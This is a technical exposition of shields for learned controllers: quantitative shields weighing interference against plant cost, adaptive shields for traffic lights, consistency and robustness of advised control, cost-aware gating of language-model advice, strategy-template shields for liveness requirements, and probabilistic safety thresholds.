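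The filter predicts the adviser's proposals by running the adviser on a simplified plant model as if every proposal took effect. Prediction errors make the corrections larger than necessary, but they don't affect safety, because the constraints on the planned path are the same as in the standard filter. The safety proof depends on a known limit on the difference between the real drone and the model. Rapid back-and-forth commands can break that limit if the engineers did not test the model at such frequencies, so reducing the oscillation also makes the limit more likely to hold.

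## Weighing interference against performance when the adviser may be wrong

The agreement game rewards the controller for following advice, whether or not the advice is good. A network trained to control traffic lights in even traffic may give poor commands during rush hour. If all its commands are safe, a shield that enforces only safety passes them on even as the queues grow. A quantitative shield also overrides a safe command when the expected penalty for following it is higher than for overriding it.

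### Two costs and a weight

The designer of a quantitative shield defines two costs. The plant cost measures how badly the plant is doing, for example by the number of cars waiting at a junction. The interference cost measures how much the shield interferes, and in the simplest version each override adds 1 to it.

A weighted automaton, which is a finite automaton with a number on every transition, computes each cost. The cost of a run is the long-run average of the numbers on the transitions it takes. Because the automaton has states, the number for a step can depend on earlier steps. For example, two states are enough to record whether the previous step was an override. The automaton can then assign 1 to the first override in a row and 2 to each further one, which favours short interventions.

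The shield minimises the combined cost

λ × interference cost + (1 − λ) × plant cost,

where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. A high λ suits an adviser that usually performs well, and a low λ suits a poor one.

The method dates from 2019 and uses no model of the adviser. It treats the adviser as an opponent who tries to maximize the combined cost. In each turn, the adviser proposes an action, the shield executes either that action or another, and the plant moves to a random next state according to an abstract MDP. This is a stochastic game, a game between two players and chance. The best shield has the lowest expected combined cost against the adviser that is worst for it.

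To see the effect of λ, suppose a plant has a single state in which a good action has zero cost, but the adviser always proposes a bad action with cost d per step. Following the advice has a combined cost of (1 − λ)d per step, and overriding it has a combined cost of λ. Overriding is therefore better exactly when λ is below d/(1 + d), which is 0.5 for d = 1 and 0.75 for d = 3.

In larger plants, λ also limits the damage that bad advice can do. A shield that ignores the adviser and always executes the best action for the plant has some average plant cost B. It overrides the adviser at most once per step, so its combined cost is at most λ + (1 − λ)B. An optimal shield's combined cost is no higher, whatever the adviser, so its average plant cost is at most B + λ/(1 − λ). Bad advice can therefore raise the average plant cost above B by at most 1 when λ = 0.5 and by at most 3 when λ = 0.75.

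### Why the shield is a lookup table

Both players have optimal strategies that are memoryless, meaning that they depend only on the current position in the game. This follows from a classical theorem on stochastic games. A position records the abstract plant state, the states of both automata and the adviser's current proposal, which together determine the possible moves, their costs and how likely each next state is. Earlier costs don't matter, because any finite number of them has no effect on a long-run average.

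The shield can therefore be a table with one entry per position, so it only has to look up an action at each step. The number of entries is the number of abstract plant states times the number of states in each automaton times the number of possible proposals.

The shield stays this simple because the designer adds the two costs together. With a separate limit for each cost, the shield could need infinite memory, even in a game without chance.

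Computing the table is harder than using it. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve these games in polynomial time. The 2019 implementation uses strategy iteration, which starts with any strategy and improves it round by round. This can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but usually takes only a few.

### The traffic-light study

The paper that introduced quantitative shields reports a test on simulated traffic lights. A deep neural network, trained for about an hour and a half on evenly distributed traffic, controlled two junctions. Each junction had its own shield, whose only inputs were the four queue lengths, capped at a maximum, and the network's command. In the abstract model, a green light removes one car from each of the two queues it serves, and each queue then gains a car with probability 1/2. The plant cost was the difference between the number of cars waiting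 north–south and east–west.

The shield had 2,592 entries, one for each combination of four queue lengths (six recorded values each) and two possible commands. It used about 60 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the network, and took minutes to compute.

The researchers judged the result by the total waiting time of all cars, which is not the quantity that the shield minimises. For most values of λ, the shield overrode the network well under 10 per cent of the time. With a small λ, it intervened more often and performance fell, because the shield is too simple to match a trained network on familiar traffic. But at λ = 0.4, the shielded network did better than the network alone, even on the kind of traffic used in training.

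When λ was 0.5 or higher, the shield never intervened. This is surprising given the costs described above, because an adviser that always favoured one direction would make the queues differ by far more than one car, and an optimal shield should override it at λ = 0.5. The researchers may have scaled the plant cost, or the trained network may never have let the queues become uneven enough to justify intervening.

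The gains were larger in rush-hour traffic, which the network had not seen in training. The researchers increased the north–south traffic and penalized the shield more for cars waiting in those directions. Performance improved for most values of λ below 0.7. Changing the arrival probabilities in the abstract model helped less.

A shield also made the choice of training data less important. The researchers trained several networks on different mixes of main-road and side-road traffic. Without a shield, a network trained with 90 per cent main-road traffic beat one trained with 65 per cent, even when the actual main-road share was 65 per cent. With a shield at λ = 0.4, the gap between the best and worst networks was much smaller.

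In another test, a poorly trained network worked well for half the simulation and then left the main road on red, which brought traffic to a standstill. A shield kept traffic flowing by altering the network's output only 20 times. It intervened because the penalty for uneven queues had grown larger than the penalty for an override, even though it had no rule that every road must eventually get a green light.

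### From the model to the real plant

The bound on the combined cost holds for the abstract model. The 2019 method assumes nothing about how closely this model matches the plant, so the bound does not imply the traffic results, which were measured in a simulator.

*Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (Meyer, Rungger and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which the worst-case cost in the abstraction is an upper bound on the worst-case cost in the plant. The abstraction must include every move the plant can make, and each abstract step must cost at least as much as any real step it represents. The traffic model fails the second condition because it caps the queues. If the cap is 6, a queue of 20 cars adds no more to the shield's cost than a queue of 6.

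A bound that carries over can still be a poor guide to performance. Meyer and colleagues computed controllers for a building's air conditioning and for a cart that balances a pole. The controllers with the best guaranteed long-run cost typically performed poorly in simulation. Controllers that gave less weight to the distant future had weaker guarantees but lower average costs. The costs differed by a factor of up to 50 depending on this weighting. One likely reason is that the worst case in an abstraction includes sequences of disturbances that the plant rarely or never produces.

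### Adding a hard safety requirement

A quantitative shield on its own may accept a safety violation if the cost of avoiding it is too high. Giving violations a high plant cost has the same weakness as adding a large penalty to the reward.

The remedy is again to remove unsafe actions before optimising. Meyer and colleagues do this for controllers without an adviser, then minimise, for example, the energy used or the number of times the controller changes its output.

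For a quantitative shield, the algorithm deletes from every position of the stochastic game the shield's moves that execute an unsafe action, so the shield has to override the adviser whenever it proposes one. The weight λ only affects the choice among safe actions, even when λ = 1.

As long as the model includes every possible outcome, wrong probabilities can make the shield choose a worse safe action, but not an unsafe one.

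### Shields that adapt to new conditions

A fixed model becomes outdated when an accident diverts traffic onto side roads. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* therefore updates the model while the plant is running and regularly computes a new shield.

To estimate the probabilities, the method keeps a count for every possible next state. After each step, it multiplies the counts for the current state and action by a factor below 1 and adds 1 to the count of the state that followed. The new estimate for each state is its count divided by the sum of the counts. One example has 162 possible next states, initial counts of 1 and a factor of 0.9. A single observation raises the observed state's estimated probability from 0.006 to 0.013. Older observations gradually lose weight, so the estimates can follow a change in traffic.

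The method also refines the abstraction by including longer queues in the next model if a queue has grown longer than the current one can represent. At a single junction, for example, the model's maximum queue lengths started at 3 and rose to between 4 and 14 during the simulation.

Frequent updates require fast synthesis. The method therefore doesn't treat the adviser as an opponent, but estimates the probability of each command along with the traffic. Without a second player, the game becomes an ordinary MDP. The table compares the time needed to compute a shield:

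| Maximum queue length | Adviser as opponent | Adviser as a source of random commands |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 7 | 85 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| 9 | 632 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 10 | over 900 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| 30 | over 900 seconds | 15.5 seconds |

According to the paper, both kinds of shield performed equally well, but the faster one has no cost guarantee that holds for every possible adviser. If the adviser's behaviour changes suddenly, the shield uses outdated probabilities until its estimates are updated to match.

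In the first experiment, the lights at a single junction changed every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, the share of cars arriving on one road rose to 65 per cent. After an initial 1,000 seconds, the method computed a new shield every 500 seconds. The researchers weighted interference and performance equally but set the penalty per override at 5, 7 or 9, which is equivalent to a λ of about 0.83, 0.88 or 0.9 with a penalty of 1. All three shields eventually reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude. The shields with higher penalties started intervening later, because an override was justified only once the model had recorded longer queues.

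A second simulation blocked a highway in Helsinki and put shields at six junctions. Waiting times again fell by orders of magnitude. In both cases, the original controller could not adapt to the new traffic, so the experiments don't show how much a shield would improve one that can adapt.

The weight λ itself stays fixed while these shields run, whereas *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents shields whose enforcement can be tuned at runtime.

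### Consistency and robustness

Researchers who study online algorithms, which act on each input before later ones arrive, have a related way of judging the use of untrusted advice. They take the ratio of an algorithm's cost to the lowest possible cost. An algorithm is consistent if this ratio is close to 1 when the advice is good, and robust if it stays below some limit however bad the advice is.

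*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) defines consistency and robustness for MDPs using expected costs. An algorithm is k-consistent if its expected cost is at most k times the optimum when the advice contains no errors, and l-robust if its expected cost is at most l times the optimum however wrong the advice is. For example, the expected cost of a 1.1-consistent and 3-robust controller is at most 10 per cent above the optimum with perfect advice, and at most three times the optimum with any advice.

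The bound of B + λ/(1 − λ) for quantitative shields is a robustness guarantee, expressed as a difference instead of a ratio. These shields have no matching consistency guarantee. Because the shield is designed on the assumption that later proposals will be bad, it may avoid a state where the plant would perform best with good advice but where the shield would have to override a bad adviser at every step.

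Li and colleagues' method, PROP, combines the adviser with a trusted baseline policy whose cost is at most some multiple R of the lowest possible cost. At each step, both propose an action, such as a heating level. PROP then executes whichever action within a certain distance of the baseline's is closest to the adviser's.

If the adviser supplies only actions, PROP moves a fixed share τ of the way from the baseline's action to the adviser's. With a baseline action of 10, an adviser's action of 20 and τ = 0.8, it executes 18. This is 2 units off if the adviser was right and 8 units off if the baseline was right. Increasing τ reduces the first error but increases the second. Li and colleagues prove that the ratio exceeds 1 by at most an amount proportional to 1 − τ when the advice is perfect, and exceeds R by at most an amount proportional to τ when it is not. They also prove that no choice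 of τ makes both amounts substantially smaller.

This impossibility result applies to PROP with a fixed share. It doesn't rule out another algorithm doing better with the same advice, and Li and colleagues list the lack of a more general analysis as a limitation.

PROP can avoid the trade-off if the adviser also supplies action values, which here estimate the total remaining cost. PROP can check these estimates as the run proceeds. Suppose the adviser predicts a remaining cost of 20 for the executed action. If the step costs 3 and the adviser then predicts a further 19, the total is 22, so the first prediction was 2 too low. PROP adds up these errors and reduces the permitted distance from the baseline as their sum grows. Once the distance reaches zero, PROP executes the baseline's actions.

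With suitable settings, this version is 1-consistent, and its robustness limit exceeds R by an amount that tends to zero as the run gets longer. An action alone contains no prediction that PROP could check, so a fixed share gives no way to tell during the run whether the adviser is trustworthy.

### Mixing two good policies can fail

With a fixed τ, PROP executes a weighted average of two actions. Its guarantee requires a baseline under which the effects of an earlier deviation die out quickly. Without such a baseline, averaging can be dangerous even if both policies work well on their own.

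Suppose the state of a plant consists of two numbers, p and q, which the controller should bring to zero, and each action sets the next state directly. One policy moves the plant from (p, q) to (4q, 0), and the other moves it to (0, 4p). Starting from (1, 1), the first policy goes to (4, 0) and the second to (0, 4), and both reach (0, 0) on the next step. An equal mix of their actions moves the plant to (2q, 2p), so from (1, 1) both numbers double at every step.

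*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that for almost any linear policy and any fixed mixing weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second linear policy that stabilises the plant on its own but makes the mixture unstable. The theorem requires a state with at least two dimensions and actions that can influence each dimension independently.

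The paper's method starts with full trust in a neural network and shifts towards a linear baseline policy, lowering trust at every step until it reaches zero or the plant reaches its target. Trust never rises again. Li and colleagues prove that the plant approaches its target exponentially fast if the part of its behaviour missing from the linear model is small enough. They also bound the cost ratio, but only if the network's actions are close to optimal.

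The adaptive method was tested on electric car charging, using a network trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Charging patterns then changed as more people worked from home. On days after the change, the adaptive method's average reward was 1,951, compared with 1,540 for the network alone. On days before the change, the two did about equally well.

In *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025), the controller adjusts its trust in the adviser using the errors observed so far. The adviser predicts future conditions, such as disturbances, and the controller plans with a mix of these predictions and standard assumptions. The controller learns how good a prediction was only after several steps, so each trust update uses old information. For linear plants with quadratic costs, the cost ratio approaches 1 over long runs if the total prediction error grows slowly enough.

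### Limited loss and hard safety

Consistency and robustness limit how much performance a controller loses, and the designer can accept a larger loss with bad advice in return for a smaller one with good advice. A hard safety requirement doesn't allow this trade, and only penalizing collisions would not rule them out.

PROP also requires a baseline that can recover from earlier mistakes, as a heating system can after one wrong setting. A car that has driven over a cliff cannot recover, so the controller has to rule out driving over it before choosing how closely to follow the adviser.

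Li's 2025 method separates safety from performance by assuming that the plant always has an action that keeps it within its permitted states, and that any action allowed under one possible set of conditions is allowed under all of them. A wrong prediction can then make the controller choose an action that performs poorly, but not a forbidden one.

Without such an assumption, mixing actions can be unsafe. With an obstacle ahead, steering left and steering right may both be safe, while their average leads straight into it. A shield must therefore check the mixed action, even if it has already checked both proposals. The problem doesn't arise if the controller picks one of the two safe actions at random.

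A constraint can also protect performance. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) presents an algorithm that stays as close as possible to a robust policy, subject to constraints that keep its result within a chosen factor of what the advice would achieve. The constraints account for what the advised policy could still earn with its remaining resources. They hold at every step and guarantee consistency, but they would not prevent a safety violation unless the designer added constraints for that.

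### When advice costs money

So far, the controller has received free advice at every step. But each call to a large language model takes time and money, so a controller also has to decide when to ask. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) uses separate rules for requesting advice and for acting on it.

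Before calling the model, the controller predicts which answers the model might give and what it would do after each. Suppose it assigns probability 0.6 to the answer "left", which would improve its expected return by 0.05, and probability 0.4 to an answer that would change nothing. The expected gain from the call is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The controller subtracts a margin for errors in this estimate, say 0.01, and makes the call only if the remaining 0.02 is at least as large as the penalty for calling.

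Once the adviser answers, the controller estimates a range for the value of every action. It executes the advised action only if the lower end of that action's range is within a set tolerance of the highest upper end of any range. The action must also look at least as good as the controller's own choice. Otherwise the controller ignores the advice. A smaller penalty for asking therefore leads to more calls, but it doesn't loosen the conditions for executing the advice.

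Shihab and colleagues tested this on two tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions. The table gives the average return and the total number of calls in 60 episodes with the smaller of two language models, averaged over 20 training runs:

| Rule for asking | First task: return | Calls | Second task: return | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
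| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When the estimated value covers the price | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Asking the adviser at every step made the agent worse on both tasks, because the advice often overrode a policy that was already improving. The selective rule helped on the first task with over 97 per cent fewer calls. It made no significant difference on the second task, although the controller still called the adviser 59 times.

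The controller's choice of when to ask for advice may have contributed little to this gain. A simple schedule that made the same number of calls early in each episode did about as well on both tasks, with both language models. The theory behind the rule also doesn't cover the margin used here, and with the margin that the theorem requires, the controller never asked for advice.

With the test for executing advice, the controller still executed about 47 per cent of the answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, and it rejected about a third of the good ones. Without the test, it executed every corrupted answer, but when half of the answers were corrupted, its average return was slightly higher than with the test. Even if the estimated ranges are correct, the test only limits how much expected reward an executed action can lose. Under a hard safety requirement, a shield would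 still have to check every action, including those the controller chooses without asking for advice.

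## Requirements that something must eventually happen

A safety shield keeps the plant inside a winning region, but this is not enough for a liveness requirement such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again".

### Why no single step is wrong

Suppose a warehouse robot can work or drive to its charger. It must keep returning to the charger, but the designer sets no deadline because nobody knows how long the battery lasts. Wherever the robot is and whatever it has done so far, it can still meet this requirement, so every state belongs to the winning region. A shield that only keeps the robot in this region therefore allows every proposal. If the adviser always proposes one more step of work, the robot never charges. This run violates the requirement, but it has no first wrong step at which the shield could have intervened.

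For the same reason, this game has no most permissive strategy, although every safety game has one. The strategy "work n steps, charge, and repeat" wins for every n. A strategy that allowed all of these runs would have to permit another step of work after any number of steps, so it would also allow the robot to work forever and would not be winning. Someone has to decide how long the robot may put off charging, and the methods below differ mainly in how that decision is made.

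### Büchi and parity conditions

A Büchi condition requires the run to visit a set of marked states infinitely often. In temporal logic, the robot's requirement is G F charging, and the marked states are those in which the robot charges.

A parity condition gives every state a whole number, called its colour. A run satisfies the condition if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. The Büchi condition is the special case in which marked states have colour 2 and all others have colour 1. If the designer also wants alarms to stop eventually, alarm states get colour 3. If alarms recur forever, the highest recurring colour is 3 and the run fails, however often the robot charges. If they stop, only colours 1 and 2 recur, and the run succeeds if the robot charges infinitely often and fails otherwise. Every formula of linear temporal logic translates into a parity condition on a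 larger game, so a method for parity conditions covers safety, liveness and any mixture of the two.

### What a visit costs in mean payoff

Liveness requirements also complicate optimising a reward. Suppose each step of work gives a reward of 1, and a trip to the charger takes two steps that give 0. If the robot works n steps between trips, its mean payoff is n/(n + 2), which is 0.8 for n = 8 and 0.98 for n = 98. No fixed n is optimal, because a larger n always gives a higher mean payoff.

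The robot can still reach a mean payoff of exactly 1 by making its trips ever rarer. If it works one step before the first trip, two before the second and so on, then after 100 trips it has earned 5,050 in 5,250 steps, an average of 0.96. After 1,000 trips the average is 0.996, and it tends to 1 even though the robot charges infinitely often.

This schedule needs unbounded memory. A controller with m memory states that works m steps in a row must be in the same memory state twice, and from then on it repeats itself and never leaves, so it has to make a trip after fewer than m steps of work. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, use a similar example for mean-payoff parity games, in which the controller maximises its worst-case mean payoff while satisfying a parity condition. They prove that the controller always has an optimal strategy in these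 games, although it may need infinite memory, whereas the opponent needs none. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) shows that if the controller has an optimal strategy with finite memory, it also has one with no memory.

Memory is a small problem in practice, since a seven-bit counter is enough for n = 98. The mean payoff is a larger problem because it rewards the controller for putting off the requirement. For example, a robot that charges once a century satisfies the formula and gets an almost perfect score.

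A designer who accepts slightly less than the maximum can use a finite controller. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) reduces this case to an energy parity game, in which the controller starts with some credit and must satisfy the parity condition without its balance ever falling below zero. If the target is 0.98 and we subtract it from every reward, each step of work raises the balance by 0.02 and each trip lowers it by 1.96. With a starting credit of 1.96 and 98 steps of work between trips, the balance never falls below zero.

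The reduction works because a fixed finite-memory controller leaves only finitely many combinations of plant state and memory. If the rewards on some cycle of these combinations had a negative sum, the environment could repeat that cycle forever and push the average below the target. The rewards on every cycle therefore sum to at least zero, which limits how far the balance can fall. *Energy Parity Games* (2010) proves that the two kinds of game are equally hard up to a polynomial factor.

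### A sure requirement and an expected cost

The difficulty grows when the plant is random, the requirement must hold on every run, and the controller minimises its expected cost. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) gives an example in which no controller with finite memory comes close to the lowest expected cost.

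Working costs the robot 1 per step. It can try a shared charger, which is available with probability 1/2 and costs 10 to use, or retire to a private dock, where it meets the requirement forever at a cost of 10 per step. It must not rely on the shared charger alone, because that charger could always be occupied, even though the probability of this is zero.

A finite-memory controller has to retire after some fixed number of failed attempts in a round, say 20. It then retires in each round with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Over infinitely many rounds it is certain to retire eventually, so its long-run cost is 10. With infinite memory, the controller can allow 10 attempts in the first round, 11 in the second and so on. The probability that it ever retires is then at most 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹ + … = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2 per cent. If the stretches of work between rounds also grow long enough,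 the expected cost is about 1.02. Allowing more attempts brings the cost closer to 1, but no controller reaches 1, because one that never retires violates the requirement on some run.

The gap between 10 and 1 makes the practical difference look larger than it is. With 1,000 steps of work per round, the finite controller retires after a billion steps on average, which may be longer than the robot lasts.

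To compute the best value, Almagor and colleagues first delete all states from which the controller cannot surely satisfy the parity condition. They then look for good end components, which are sets of states whose highest colour is even and in which the controller can stay forever and reach every state from every other with positive probability. They assign each component the lowest average cost the controller can achieve inside it when it ignores the parity condition. An ordinary MDP algorithm then finds the lowest-cost way to reach and stay in such components. Only the first step is hard, because it requires solving a parity game, for which they assume no polynomial algorithm.

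If the requirement only has to hold with probability 1, the whole computation takes polynomial time. The robot can then keep trying the shared charger, and a finite-memory controller can bring the cost arbitrarily close to 1.

### Putting a limit on the delay

A deadline turns the liveness requirement into a safety specification, so the methods for shields apply again. Bernet and colleagues showed in 2002 how to do this without excluding too many runs. Every parity game has a winning strategy that allows every run of every memoryless winning strategy. Their algorithm finds it by reducing the parity game to a safety game, and its worst-case running time matches the best bounds then known for finding the winning region.

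The algorithm can turn a Büchi condition into a safety condition by counting visits to unmarked states. If the game has k unmarked states, a memoryless winning strategy visits at most k of them between two marked states. Otherwise it would visit the same unmarked state twice, and the environment could make it repeat that loop forever. The algorithm can therefore add a counter that resets at every marked state, and treat a count above k as a violation. The most permissive strategy in the resulting safety game allows every behaviour that the memoryless winning strategies allow.

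This limit can be very tight. In a model with just a workplace and a charger, k is 1, so the robot would have to leave the workplace as soon as it arrived. But any larger limit also gives a safety game. If the designer allows 98 steps of work between trips, the shield allows every proposal to work until the counter reaches 98 and then sends the robot to charge. With an adviser that always proposes work, the robot still earns 0.98 per step. However, the counter can multiply the number of states by up to 99, and the designer has to choose the delay in advance.

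Bouyer and colleagues instead assign a penalty to each action that a strategy blocks, and define the most permissive strategy as the one with the lowest long-run average penalty. Such a strategy always exists. For the robot, however, it blocks "work" less and less often, so the average penalty tends to zero and the delays again grow without limit.

### Strategy templates

*Follow the STARs*, by Anand, Nayak, Raha and Schmuck, leaves the timing to a shield that adjusts the adviser's probabilities at runtime. The name stands for "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields". A strategy template describes infinitely many winning strategies by three kinds of local condition on pairs of a state and an action:

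- The run never uses an unsafe pair.
- The run uses a co-live pair only finitely often.
- If the run visits the states of a live group infinitely often, it also takes actions from that group infinitely often.

In a warehouse where the robot must keep returning to its charger, the moves from distance 3 to distance 2 form one live group, those from distance 2 to distance 1 another, and so on. A robot that is at distance 3 infinitely often must move to distance 2 infinitely often, and, by the same rule at each shorter distance, it reaches the charger infinitely often. Co-live pairs matter for requirements such as "alarms stop at some point", which allow the robot to trigger a few alarms before then.

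The algorithm computes such a template from the game before the plant starts, with the same worst-case running time as computing a single winning strategy. The template is consistent with the earlier argument that no most permissive strategy exists, because a live group is a condition on the whole infinite run and doesn't determine which actions are permitted at a given step. The shield therefore still has to decide when to take a live action.

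### Blending advice with pending obligations

The adviser has to supply a probability μ(a) for every action a. The shield keeps a counter for each co-live pair, with the number of times the run has used it. It keeps another for each live group, with the number of visits to the group's states since the run last took one of the group's actions. At each step it then changes the probabilities as follows:

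- An unsafe action gets weight 0.
- A co-live action gets weight μ(a) − γ · count.
- An action in a live group gets weight μ(a) + γ · count.
- Every other action keeps its weight μ(a).

Here γ > 0 is the enforcement parameter. The shield replaces negative weights with 0 and rescales the rest so they sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ, rescales again, and draws the action to execute.

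Suppose the adviser gives "work" a probability of 0.98 and "leave for the charger" 0.02, and θ is 0.01. After c consecutive steps of work, the probability of "leave" rises to (0.02 + γc)/(1 + γc). Once the probability of "work" falls to θ, the shield removes that action and the robot is certain to leave.

| γ | Probability of leaving after 10 steps of work | Robot certain to leave after |
|---|---|---|
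| no shield | 2% | never |
| 0.01 | 11% | 9,700 steps |
| 0.1 | 51% | 970 steps |
| 1 | 91% | 97 steps |

When the robot leaves, the counter returns to zero and the adviser's original probabilities apply again. Without the threshold, the probability of working would never reach zero, and a run without charging would remain possible. The weight of a co-live action reaches zero sooner, after at most ten uses when γ = 0.1.

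The rule fails if the adviser gives an unsafe action a probability of 1, since all weights are then zero. Adding a small probability to every action beforehand prevents this.

γ can change while the plant is running, unlike the weight λ in a quantitative shield. For example, an operator can raise γ when the battery is low and lower it afterwards. The shield can also take on new requirements at runtime by combining their templates, as long as the plant is in a state from which all the requirements can be met together. If an action becomes permanently unavailable, the shield marks it as unsafe and resolves any conflicts this causes in the template.

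### How much reward the shield costs

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy's reward can come arbitrarily close to the adviser's. If every state belongs to the winning region, then for any ε > 0 there are values of γ and θ for which the shielded policy's discounted reward is less than ε below the adviser's. This is because a discounted reward depends almost entirely on the first part of the run, where a small γ hardly changes the probabilities.

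The mean payoff depends on the whole run, so the theorem needs a further condition. For a Büchi requirement, the winning region must also be strongly connected, which means that the plant can get from every state to every other with positive probability. Then, for any ε > 0 and suitable γ and θ,

mean payoff with the shield > mean payoff without it − ε.

The condition matters if, for example, the charger is behind a one-way door and the robot can earn 1 per step before the door but nothing beyond it. The shield must eventually send the robot through, so the mean payoff falls from 1 to 0, however small γ is. If the robot can return, each trip takes only a few steps, and a small γ makes trips rare. For general parity conditions, the controller must also be able to follow each odd colour with a higher even one. When the plant has several suitable regions, the shield would have to steer towards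 the most profitable one, but it has no access to the rewards.

How small γ must be depends on the adviser. Let m be the highest probability below 1 with which the adviser ignores a live group's actions in any of that group's states. The proof's bound on the average interference has a term proportional to γ/(1 − m)². For the adviser in the table above, m is 0.98, so 1/(1 − m)² is 2,500.

The theorem doesn't remove the conflict between liveness and mean payoff. A robot with two-step trips still needs 98 steps of work per trip to earn a mean payoff of 0.98. The theorem also covers only cases in which the adviser would satisfy the requirement with probability 1 anyway. An adviser that gives every action a positive probability visits every state of a strongly connected region infinitely often. The shield makes the required visits more frequent and, in one of its two versions, guarantees them.

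### Experiments with robots and a lunar lander

The main experiment used 383 random square grids, from 5 to 13 cells wide, in which a robot had to keep returning to a marked region. The adviser was a policy trained only to maximise its average reward. The rewards lay close to the marked region in 194 grids and far from it in 189. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

As γ increased, the robot visited the region more often and earned less. The loss was steeper when the rewards were far away, as the formula for the mean payoff suggests. If a trip takes 20 steps instead of 2, the robot has to work 980 steps between trips to earn a mean payoff of 0.98. The experiment also compared the shield with a simpler method that makes the adviser's choices more random. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often, because under the simpler method the robot wandered around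 the grid until it happened to arrive. The closest existing tool was not publicly available, so the experiment includes no comparison with another liveness shield.

The 2026 conference version of *Follow the STARs* adds a scalability test in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook together. The shield had to ensure that the agents produced soups with certain extra ingredients again and again. The games had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing a shield took up to about an hour.

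The third test was a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. The researchers trained a policy to land safely anywhere and then placed the pad at random. They compared a shield based on a strategy template with one that only stopped the craft from leaving the area or landing off the pad. Each row covers 200 random starts:

| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
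| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| Strategy template | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield can stop the craft from landing off the pad, but it cannot bring the craft closer to the pad. The template shield can, because the weight of moves towards the pad grows the longer the craft goes without making them.

No proof supports these figures. The craft's state has eight dimensions, but the shield used a 60 by 60 grid that records only its position. The model also assumed that every action moves the craft by exactly one cell. Even with a well-chosen γ, the craft missed the pad or failed to land in 13 per cent of the runs. The experiment is good evidence that a crude model can help an adviser, but it gives no evidence that such a model can guarantee a hard requirement.

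### What is sure, and what the shield must know

The algorithm can build the template in two ways. The sure version treats the plant's random outcomes as an opponent's choices, so the requirement holds on every run. The other version keeps the outcomes random, and the requirement holds with probability 1. Only the sure version enforces a hard requirement in the sense used for safety.

The choice matters for the shared charger if the robot has no private dock. An opponent could keep the charger occupied forever, so the robot has no winning strategy in the sure version. With random outcomes, the robot finds the charger free infinitely often with probability 1. But it can't guarantee meeting any deadline, because it could fail any number of times in a row.

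The sure version does limit the delay. The run can visit the states of a live group at most about K = (1/θ − 1)/γ times before it must take one of the group's actions. For γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, K is 990. But the limits multiply when the route to the charger passes through several groups, because the robot may stall at each distance and then turn back. By the bound in the proof, two extra groups can reduce the guaranteed frequency of visits by a factor of 990², or almost a million. Such delays are extremely unlikely, and a stricter choice of γ and θ shortens them. Anand and colleagues state that, for a Büchi requirement in a strongly connected region, suitable values can guarantee any frequency up to one visit per |Q| steps, where |Q| is the number of states. On a 13 by 13 grid, that is one visit every 169 steps on average. If the battery lasts 100 steps, the designer should state that deadline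 as a safety specification.

The algorithm computes the template from the plant's transition graph, which lists the possible outcomes of each action. It does not need the probabilities of those outcomes, the rewards, or a model of the adviser. For example, the template is the same whether the shared charger is free half the time or once in a hundred attempts, although the robot needs 2 attempts on average in the first case and 100 in the second.

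The graph has to be right, and for liveness it can be wrong in more ways than for safety. In the sure version, as with a safety shield, an outcome that exists only in the model does not weaken the guarantee, because it only gives the opponent another option. In the version with probability 1, such an outcome can break the guarantee. For example, if the model lists "the charger becomes free" as possible but the charger is broken, the robot keeps trying forever. Anand and colleagues note that a simplified plant model would have to include too many outcomes for safety and too few for liveness, and they leave building such models to future work.

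## Safety guaranteed only up to a probability

Safety shields and the sure version of a strategy template both need a winning region, and some plants have none. If a drone's motor can fail at any moment, an opponent who controls the failures can crash the drone from every state in the air. In other plants a winning region exists, but a shield that keeps the plant inside it blocks almost everything the adviser proposes. Heck, Macák and colleagues tested such a shield on a small slippery grid with a pit, and it allowed only 2 per cent of a trained adviser's actions (*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, 2026).

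The designer can then replace the hard requirement with a probabilistic one, that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most ν. With ν = 0.05, up to one run in twenty may reach a bad state. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this limit stays the same however much reward the adviser could gain by exceeding it.

### A risk limit for every step

Let ρ(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. If the controller takes action a first and the safest actions afterwards, the risk is

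ρ(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) ρ(s′).

The usual probabilistic shield compares this number with a threshold. With an absolute threshold ε, the shield allows the action if ρ(s, a) ≤ ε. With a relative threshold, it allows the action if ρ(s, a) is close enough, in difference or ratio, to ρ(s), the risk of the safest action.

Könighofer and colleagues usually count only the bad states that the plant can reach within the next h steps, because over unlimited time even a tiny unavoidable risk at each step makes failure certain. If a motor fails with probability 0.001 per step whatever the controller does, then without a step limit ρ is 1 in every state and an absolute threshold blocks every action. Within 20 steps, the risk is about 2 per cent. The designer can set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

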